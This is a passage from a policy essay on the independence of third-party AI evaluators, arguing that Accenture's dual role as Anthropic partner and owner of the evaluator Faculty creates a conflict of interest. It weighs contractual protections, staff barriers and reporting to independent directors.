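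A contract could provide most of the protections that the law does not. It could guarantee Faculty's fees for a fixed term regardless of what Faculty finds, let Faculty publish on the same conditions as METR, and allow it to say when a redaction has changed a conclusion. Accenture could also keep the evaluators' pay, promotion and files separate from those of the teams that sell Claude. Large professional firms routinely maintain such barriers, which work reasonably well when the people on either side have different bosses.

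Marc Warner leads the company that evaluates Anthropic and, as Accenture's chief technology officer, helps set the technology strategy of one of Anthropic's largest partners. A barrier between the staff below him would not separate these two interests, because his own job involves both. Accenture could have the evaluation team report to its independent directors on anything concerning Anthropic, much as Transluce will send its full findings to a committee above OpenAI's management. Neither Accenture nor Anthropic seems to have announced such an arrangement.
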